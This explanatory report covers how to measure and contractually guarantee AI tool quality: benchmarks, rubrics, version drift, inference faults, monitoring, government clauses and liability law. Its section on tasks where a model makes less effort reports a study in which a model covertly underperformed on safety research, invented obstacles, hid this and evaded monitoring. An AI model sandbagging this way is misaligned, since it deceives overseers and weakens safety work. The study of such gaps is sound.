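GDPval avoids the need to define quality by having graders judge which of two pieces of work is better. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created them from their own work. On a subset of 220 tasks in 2025, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

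A customer could use such a figure to decide whether a tool is worth trying. In GDPval, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional reviews one attempt and redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough. With a probability w that it is, and ignoring the model's own working time, the average time is

109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes.

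This is less than 404 minutes only if w is more than 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o's work was better than the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, so by this calculation using it would have slowed the work. GPT-5's work was better in 39.0%, so using it would have made the work about 12% faster.

The calculation leaves out the damage that serious mistakes can do, and so would a guarantee based on the win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

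Comparisons are expensive too. At GDPval's average cost of $86 per review, grading 300 pieces of work once would cost about $26,000. No one would pay that much to test a tool that saves a company a few thousand dollars a year.

### Asking whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard closer to that of an ordinary contract. It collects 240 projects, including animations, architectural designs and data analysis, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

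Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgment with a written explanation.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model it describes had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, and the other models it lists scored between 18% and 21%. Open-ended work can therefore be measured well enough to show large changes in ability.

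Turning the score into a useful promise is harder. With about 240 projects, a score of 41.3% supports a lower bound of about 36% at 95% confidence, so a vendor could promise that at least 36% of its work on similar projects would be acceptable. The customer still wouldn't know which projects were acceptable, or whether the others needed a small correction or were worthless. Someone would have to review every project without a freelancer's finished version for comparison. The promise also wouldn't cover projects that require talking with the client, because the index leaves those out.

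Measured performance depends heavily on which projects are tested, so a vendor could truthfully quote very different figures. In October 2025, no agent could do more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, while Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks. Both tests compared AI work with a professional's, but GDPval concentrates on self-contained office work with precise instructions.

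Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41.3%, they would agree only 52% of the time. The reported agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on the work of current models, which includes many more borderline cases.

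A vendor could also let the customer decide whether to accept each piece of work. This removes doubt about whose standard applies. But a customer who pays only for accepted work has a reason to reject work that is good enough, so the contract would need a neutral person to settle disputes.

### A promise for a research memo

Suppose a consultancy buys a tool that writes two-page memos about how new regulations will affect its clients. It orders about 1,000 memos a quarter. "High-quality research" would be impossible to enforce, so the two sides agree on a rubric:

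| Item | Who checks it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every cited document exists | A program | Required |
| Every figure matches its source | A reviewer | Required |
| The cited source supports each factual claim | A reviewer | Required |
| The memo answers the question in the order | A reviewer | Required |
| It covers the points that the analyst listed in the order | A reviewer | Three of these four |
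| It gives a source or a stated assumption for each forecast | A reviewer | Three of these four |
| It describes the strongest objection to its conclusion | A reviewer | Three of these four |
| The first paragraph states the conclusion | A reviewer | Three of these four |

The item about forecasts replaces a vaguer one about not overstating certainty. The item about factual claims keeps the tool from padding its memos with made-up claims.

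The vendor promises that at least 80% of memos will pass each quarter. Two reviewers, drawn from a panel both sides approved, grade a random sample of 200 memos, and a third reviewer settles any disagreement. The vendor passes if no more than 30 memos fail, which shows with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 20%.

A tool has to be quite good to reach 80%. Suppose it satisfies each of the four required items 98% of the time and each of the other four 90% of the time, independently. The chance that a memo meets all four required items is 0.98⁴, or 92%, and the chance that it meets at least three of the others is 95%. The tool therefore satisfies 94% of all items, but only about 87% of its memos pass. A vendor with this tool would pass the quarterly test nearly nine times in ten, but would almost always fail a test for a 10% limit on failures.

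The 80% level also allows for some disagreement between reviewers. If the first two reviewers split on 10% of memos, the failure rate would be about 8% when only unanimous failures count and 18% when one objection is enough. Both are within the 20% limit. If the limit were 10%, whether the vendor had kept its promise would depend on how split votes were counted.

Grading is the main expense. If each review takes half an hour, 400 reviews take 200 hours a quarter, not counting the time spent resolving split decisions. The consultancy could save money by testing once a year, but it would discover any decline much later.

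A memo can pass every item and still be useless, for example if it answers the question correctly but misses a court case that everyone in the industry is talking about. The consultancy could also record the share of memos that its analysts send to clients without rewriting. The vendor would probably agree to report that share but not guarantee it, because it depends on the analysts' habits as well as the memos.

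## Keeping a guarantee true as models and uses change

A consultancy that tests its AI tool's research memos every quarter learns how well the tool performed that quarter. By the next quarter, the developer may have replaced the model, its servers may have developed a fault, or the analysts may have started requesting harder memos. Any of these changes can push the failure rate above the promised limit, and each needs a different remedy.

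### New versions and retired models

A model's general name may refer to whichever version is current, while a snapshot's name, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", always refers to the same version. If a vendor tests a snapshot but sends its customers' requests to the general name, its test result may be for a model it no longer uses.

The best-known evidence of such changes is old. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked whether each number in a set was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version only 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the set was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The test therefore could not show whether GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes, though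 many people took it as proof that the model had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84% to 51%.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This was largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had not removed them or checked whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the drop is weak evidence about the model's ability. But the new version failed for any company whose software ran the code exactly as it arrived. Deployers therefore need to know about changes in behaviour even when the model is as capable as before.

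Choosing a snapshot prevents surprises of this kind until the developer retires it. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that on 30 September Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot on 30 November. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to close on the same day, so some customers had to replace their testing software while choosing a new model. A vendor that signed a one-year contract in August based on tests of the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot would have needed another model by the end of the fourth month. The contract should therefore specify the test a successor must pass and what happens if none passes in time.

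The most efficient way to compare two versions is to run both on the same tickets. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 tickets and the new one on 32. If these results came from two separate samples, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. But suppose both versions ran on the same tickets, and the new one failed on 18 that the old one got right and got right 6 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 tickets would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 18 to 6 or worse would happen only about 1% of the time. This comparison removes much of the noise because it leaves out the tickets on which the versions agree.

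### Faults in the software that runs the model

A snapshot fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that it learned in training. It does not fix the servers and software that use those numbers to produce text. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September while the service went on answering requests:

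- Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer inputs.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change in how the software picked the most likely tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the software sometimes left out the most likely token.

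The first fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If misdirected requests failed 10% of the time and others 2%, the fault would at first have raised the overall failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any affordable sample to detect. At its peak, it would have added about 1.3 points. The system also tended to send a person's later requests to the same wrong servers, so some customers had good reason to complain while others saw nothing wrong.

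Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Deployers should also continuously test the systems their customers use, since a test on a separate copy of the model would have missed all three faults.

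Differences between servers matter even more for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them. In August 2025, Willison reported on a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b across many hosts. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model scored 93.3% on several hosts, 80% on Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% on CompactifAI, the lowest. Azure was running older software that ignored the setting for high reasoning effort, so a score from another host would have misled its customers even though they were using the right model. A guarantee for an open-weight model should specify the host and the settings as well as the model.

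### The developer interface and the consumer product

A company may also offer the same model to programmers through a developer interface and to the public through a website or app, where the company may add instructions, web search and safeguards. Test results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before that month's US elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been switched off. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

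If the nonprofit is right, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's high error rate. Anthropic's objection is still fair for any such test, and it also applies to good results. A deployer that builds on the developer interface cannot rely on a good result from the consumer website, because the deployer may have to supply the safeguards itself.

### Different answers to the same request

Even if nobody changes anything, a model may answer the same request differently from one minute to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes this to changes in how many other requests the server is handling. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the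 two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A server may split up its sums differently for a large batch of requests than for a small one, and so arrive at slightly different probabilities for the next token.

The lab asked an open-weight model from the Qwen family to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City". When the lab rewrote the key operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were the same. The improved version was slower, however. In one test, it took 42 seconds to do what the ordinary software did in 26.

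This variation is mostly harmless for a statistical guarantee. If a ticket has a one in ten chance of a faulty summary, the measured failure rate already includes that chance, provided the vendor tested with the same settings it uses for customers. The variation causes more trouble in a dispute, because a customer may report a wrong summary and the vendor may get a correct one when it runs the ticket again. The vendor should keep a copy of every output it delivers, with the snapshot and settings that produced it, so that the parties can grade the summary the customer received.

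### When requests get harder

A bound on the failure rate can also expire because of something the customer does. Suppose the ticket tool fails on 12% of long email chains and 1% of other tickets. Its overall failure rate then depends on the mix:

| Share of long chains | Overall failure rate | Faulty summaries per 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.55% | 620 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 840 |
| 20% | 3.2% | 1,280 |
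| 30% | 4.3% | 1,720 |

The tool passes its test when long chains make up 5% of tickets. The support desk then closes its phone line, people with complicated problems write instead, and long chains rise to 20% of tickets. The tool now breaks its 3% limit, although the model handles every kind of ticket as well as before. The vendor will say the customer changed the job, and the customer will say it bought a tool for whatever tickets arrive. A contract can settle this in advance by stating which mixes of tickets the guarantee covers, for instance those with up to 15% long chains.

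The change also invalidates the thresholds used in guarantees for single answers, because the new tickets are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

If the vendor knows the new mix, it can often reuse its old test by reweighting. It gives each graded ticket a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share, then takes the weighted average. Suppose the original test of 1,000 tickets had 6 failures among 50 long chains and 10 among the other 950, or 1.6% in all. For the new mix, each long chain gets a weight of 20/5 = 4 and each other ticket a weight of 80/95 ≈ 0.84. The new estimate is

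(6 × 4 + 10 × 0.84) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3.2%.

No one had to grade another ticket, but the new estimate is much less certain. Three quarters of it comes from six failures on 50 chains, and its standard error has grown from 0.4 percentage points to almost 1 point. On this evidence, the vendor could not honestly promise a failure rate below about 5%.

Reweighting assumes that each type of ticket is as hard as it used to be. If the new long chains are angrier or more technical than the old ones, the tool may fail on more than 12% of them, and reweighting will not detect this. The method also cannot handle a type of ticket that was absent from the test. After a new product launches, the old sample has no tickets about it to weight more heavily. The only remedy is to grade some of the new tickets.

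### Tasks on which a model makes less effort

A test can be as difficult as the customer's requests and still mislead if the model treats the two differently for some other reason. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), for example, OpenAI reported that its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra dropping working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable and about 10% when it was described as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was holding back.

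An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been the right response. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but the company could not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

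The finding covers a narrow kind of work and does not show that models quietly do worse on support tickets. But it weakens the common assumption that a model's score on a coding test predicts its performance on any coding task of the same difficulty. A vendor that tested its summariser on a furniture shop's tickets has little evidence about how the tool would handle a debt collector's tickets if the model tends to express doubts about debt collection.

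Testers can look for such gaps by copying OpenAI's method, keeping the task the same and changing only the description. They need about 490 independent items with each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 16% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Vendors should also draw test cases from real requests and send them in the same form, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

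### A monitoring routine

No single test catches all these changes, but two together can catch most of them and help to tell them apart. The vendor of the ticket tool could work as follows:

1. It keeps a fixed set of 1,000 graded tickets and runs the tool on them every month, and before any planned change of model, prompt or host.
2. Every week, it has people grade a random sample of 200 live summaries.
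3. It sets an alarm threshold for the weekly sample in advance.
4. When the alarm goes off, it grades a larger fresh sample to find out whether the failure rate has really risen.

If results on the fixed set get worse, the model or its software has changed, since the tickets are the same. If only the live results get worse, the cause is more likely a change in the live tickets. The fixed set may miss a fault that affects only a few servers, so the vendor should send the fixed tickets through the same system as its customers' requests, at different times of day.

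The threshold is a compromise. Suppose the tool normally fails 2% of the time, or four times in an average week. The table compares three thresholds if the rate stays at 2% for a year and if it jumps to 5%.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a jump to 5% in the first week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | 93% | 79% | over 99% |
| 10 failures | 32% | 55% | 96% |
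| 12 failures | 4% | 30% | 76% |

At ten failures, the false-alarm rate is only 0.7% in any one week, which works out to one false alarm every few years. Ten is probably the best of the three choices for this tool, because a false alarm requires some extra grading, while a month at a 5% failure rate produces 2,000 faulty summaries from 40,000 tickets, 1,200 more than usual.

A running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, is better at catching slow declines. Each week the vendor adds the number of failures and subtracts an allowance of, say, six, without letting the total fall below zero. A tool that fails 2% of the time averages four failures a week, so its total keeps returning to zero. If its failure rate rises to 4%, it averages eight, and the total climbs by about two a week until it passes a limit.

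An alarm should prompt an investigation but should not trigger a refund by itself, because with weekly checks there are many opportunities for a bad result to occur by chance. The quarterly test in the contract can decide whether a refund is due. If the vendor uses an LLM judge to monitor the rest of the traffic, it also has to keep using the same snapshot of the judge model. Otherwise, a switch to a stricter judge will look like a decline in the summariser's performance.

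### The US government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has turned some of this into contract terms. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, it announced the final version of a clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers products an agency buys mainly or partly for their language model and overrides the seller's conflicting terms. The clause does not cover models that a contractor uses only internally.

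Most of the clause concerns the protection of government data. These are the main terms on quality, as Zava and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe them:

| What the contractor owes | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|
| Access to a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts |
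| Notice of a material change that makes performance or truthfulness worse, increases bias or weakens safeguards | Within seven days of identifying it |
| Tools that let the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | Best efforts |
| A model that gives priority to accuracy and admits uncertainty | Reasonable efforts |

The clause sets no level of accuracy, so a contractor that makes reasonable efforts meets its duty however often the model is wrong. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, but the clause does not define what performance would justify doing so. The clause provides the process commitments and remedy of a full guarantee but leaves each agency to set the metric and the required level.

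The period of access to both models is the most useful of these terms if the agency is ready to use it. Zava writes that an evaluation window is "just a countdown" for an agency without its own set of tests. Grading 1,000 ticket summaries at a minute each takes about 17 hours, which fits easily into 15 days. Grading research memos could take 200 hours, which would need three full-time reviewers to finish in 15 days.

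The seven-day rule is weaker than it sounds because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. Anthropic's first fault of 2025 ran for more than three weeks before it became widespread, and a similar rule would have given customers no warning in that time. A contractor that never tests its product may never identify a change, and so never have to report one. The government's right to run its own tests makes up for this only if agencies use it.

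Contractors had objected to the June 2026 draft, which required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, replied that companies update AI services continuously and sometimes have to fix a security hole at once. It wanted the rule to exempt emergency fixes and let companies give notice through ordinary release notes. The security argument is strong, because a 30-day wait could leave the agency exposed. Release notes are a poor substitute for written notice, because an agency that depends on a model should not have to search for news that the model is being replaced.

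Companies that build products on other firms' models had a different complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that such a company often learns of a change only if the developer publishes it, and that the large developers do not negotiate their terms. It suggested that the GSA agree terms with the developers directly and publish a list of approved ones. The final clause partly addresses the complaint. When a third party retires a model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. This is fair to the contractor, but the agency's 30 days then depend on a developer that may have made no promise to the agency.

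The government's tests were also controversial. The June draft let agencies use their own benchmarks and keep the data and methods secret unless they took action against the contractor. The Business Software Alliance said that companies could not build products to meet standards they had not seen, and asked for widely accepted public benchmarks. It also said that current technology does not allow "guarantees of factual accuracy" because models are probabilistic. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its consumer terms, but neither argument rules out promising a failure rate. Public benchmarks also have a drawback, because developers can train for them.

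ACT (2026), which represents small technology companies, asked the GSA to give contractors a general description of the benchmarks when they sign, and not to change it afterwards. An agency could do this by fixing the metric, the required level and the way it chooses test cases, while keeping the cases themselves secret.

The final wording lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", an especially unclear metric. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what this meant. Two agencies could run the same test on the same answers and reach opposite results, and a contractor could not know in advance which agency it had to satisfy.

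## What the law adds to the contract

A US agency can insist on its own clauses, but most customers have to accept the vendor's terms, including any disclaimer of accuracy. Some legal duties apply whatever the terms say. Which of these duties covers a wrong answer depends on what the company advertised, whether the customer is a consumer or a business, and what kind of harm followed.

### Advertised numbers

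A company can get into legal trouble over an error rate in its advertising even if its contract promises nothing. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' care. It advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Healthcare Dive reported that in 2024 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company.

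Pieces had some evidence. It told Healthcare Dive that it picked summaries at random, used an "adversarial" AI system to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and had a physician review the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can easily undercount them, because the physician never sees the ones that the AI system misses. If the system misses half, the true rate is twice the measured one. To support the claim with 95% confidence, Pieces would also have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. Paxton's office did not answer questions about its investigation, so it is unclear what rate the office thought was right.

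Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The settlement lasts five years, though the company can ask to end it after one. Pieces must tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. If it uses such metrics in its marketing, it must also disclose how it defines and calculates them. A hospital can therefore find out what counts as "severe", but the settlement does not set a rate the summaries must meet.

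The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had clearer evidence against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the tool was only around 53% accurate in tests on non-academic AI-generated text, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing accurately, while Workado's users were submitting marketing copy. Even if the 98% figure was right for student essays, it did not apply to the text these users submitted.

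The FTC announced a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI claims is still developing. A vendor would probably be safe if it graded a random sample of its customers' real requests and advertised the upper bound on its error rate instead of the observed rate.

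In 2026, Air AI, a startup that sold AI products and business opportunities to small businesses, settled FTC charges that it misrepresented how well its products performed and falsely told buyers that a refund or buy-back guarantee protected them. The settlement bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment. The company and its operators will pay $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount, according to CFO Dive.

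In all three cases the authorities objected to what a company had claimed about its product. They did not penalise wrong output as such, and the FTC seems to want to continue that approach. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. The FTC had originally complained, in part, that Rytr could produce large numbers of customer reviews without regard for accuracy.

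In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. According to DiResta, a wrong output is not necessarily deceptive under the proposal, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. A disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, not hidden in the terms of service. Under this approach, a ticket summary with the wrong refund amount would not break the law by itself, but the vendor probably would if it advertised a 1% error rate knowing that the real rate was 5%.

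The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argues that the proposed statement is vague, exceeds the FTC's powers, and would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the statement is mainly aimed at companies that deliberately put another aim ahead of accuracy without telling users. The free speech objection is strong in those cases, because the FTC would have to decide what the accurate answer was, perhaps on a disputed political question. The objection is much weaker against the part about error rates, because the FTC could use tests to check an advertised rate, as it did for Workado's detector, without taking sides on anything controversial.

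### What EU consumers may reasonably expect

The EU's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since January 2022, gives consumers rights over the quality of the service itself. It covers people who pay for a digital service and people who provide personal data that the company uses for more than running the service. It therefore probably covers many people who use chatbots for free, since the terms of five of the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied allow the company to train on users' conversations unless they opt out. It does not cover businesses, such as a company that buys a ticket summariser for its support desk.

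Under Article 8, a service must be fit for the purposes such services normally serve. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that the consumer may reasonably expect, given its nature and any public statements about it, including advertising. A contract term that takes these rights away does not bind the consumer. The company can fall below the standard only if, when the consumer signs up, it specifically informs them that a particular characteristic departs from the standard and they expressly and separately accept this. The directive's preamble mentions ticking a box or pressing a button as ways to do so.

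A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes almost certainly fails as a waiver. It does not specify which characteristic falls short or by how much, and it usually appears below the chat window or in the terms, where nobody accepts it separately. A checkbox labelled "I accept that about one in ten answers to tax questions may be wrong" would come much closer to a valid waiver.

The company's better argument is that it doesn't need a waiver, because an occasional wrong answer doesn't depart from the standard. It can say that all language models hallucinate, so some wrong answers are normal for this type of service, and that a consumer who has read the warning can't reasonably expect perfection.

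The directive partly guards against the risk that an industry could lower the standard for everyone by selling equally unreliable products. The service must also meet reasonable expectations, which advertising can raise. A company that promotes its chatbot as a tax adviser will struggle to argue that users should have expected bad tax advice. Warnings may not change expectations much. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's proposed statement cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time.

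A court would probably not treat one wrong answer as a breach, but it might find a breach if the service was wrong far more often than comparable ones or than its advertising suggested. If a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, the burden of proof is on the company to show that the service met the standard.

The remedies are modest. The consumer can ask the company to fix the service and, if it doesn't, can get a price reduction or end the contract. Someone who pays €20 a month and loses €3,000 by following a wrong answer about tax might get part of the subscription back. National law determines whether the company also owes the €3,000.

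Regulators have so far concentrated on improving the warnings. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, under the separate rules on unfair commercial practices. DeepSeek's only warning in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The authority considered this too vague and not easily accessible, according to ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service. DeepSeek replied that nobody had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, the advertising lawyers' blog GALA reports. It then agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian, add another for legal, medical and financial questions, and work on reducing hallucinations.

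The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed this case and similar ones against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, without finding that any of the companies had broken the law. Italian users will now know that answers may be wrong, but not how often, because the announced measures do not include publishing a hallucination rate. DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is only a process commitment.

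### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a system's instructions to state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but only if the system is high-risk. Such a system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy a buyer can expect, which might include long email chains. The Act mainly treats systems as high-risk if they serve certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit or grading students, or if they are safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

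The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Suppose one company sells the ticket summariser and another sells a tool that ranks job applicants, both built on the same OpenAI model. Only the second company has to declare its tool's accuracy. OpenAI has no such duty, because its general-purpose model is a component with no high-risk purpose of its own. Developers of such models have other duties under the Act, including providing technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks.

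An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may take on the duty itself, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person for hiring decisions. That rule protects applicants, but it also helps OpenAI show that it did not intend its product for a high-risk use.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of metric largely to the seller. The company with the ranking tool could declare that its tool agrees with recruiters 80% of the time on the company's own test set, which may be a poor measure of whether good applicants get interviews. But a buyer could still copy the declared figure into the contract and specify a remedy if the tool falls short of it.

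No company has to declare anything under Article 15 yet. The duty was going to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act have moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### When a wrong answer injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whereas lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 law it replaces did. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, and no contract term can exclude that liability. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a claim about an AI product might reach the developer of the model inside it.

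The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data was for professional use. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses aren't covered. A patient who ends up in hospital because a health app doubled the dose of a medicine might be able to claim under the directive, but a customer who loses $200 because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for a refund could not.

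The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about a language model would be hard for an outsider, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. A vendor that kept its promise of at most 3% errors can still be liable, because patients may be entitled to expect more safety than the contract requires.

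It is less certain that a wrong sentence can be a defect at all. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a health tip printed in the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

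The maker of the health app would argue that its wrong dose is information too. The patient could reply that a newspaper only prints advice that a person wrote, while the app's software produces the advice, so the fault lies in the software. The patient's argument seems better, at least for a product sold to give health advice, but the courts have not yet settled the point.

National law still largely governs financial losses from wrong answers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove claims against careless AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

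### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerned a purely financial loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

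In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

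The ruling does not bind other courts. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably simpler than today's. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked, and it would apply at least as well to a language model answering a company's customers.

Claims against the developers of general assistants have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia rejected Walters' defamation claim, partly because OpenAI warns users that its output may be wrong and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Later that year, however, a court in Hamburg treated a false statement by xAI's chatbot, Grok, as xAI's own and issued an interim order against the company. Grok had written that taxpayers funded the campaign group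 Campact.

In a Chinese case, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and, when the user objected, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued the company behind the chatbot. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, which had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

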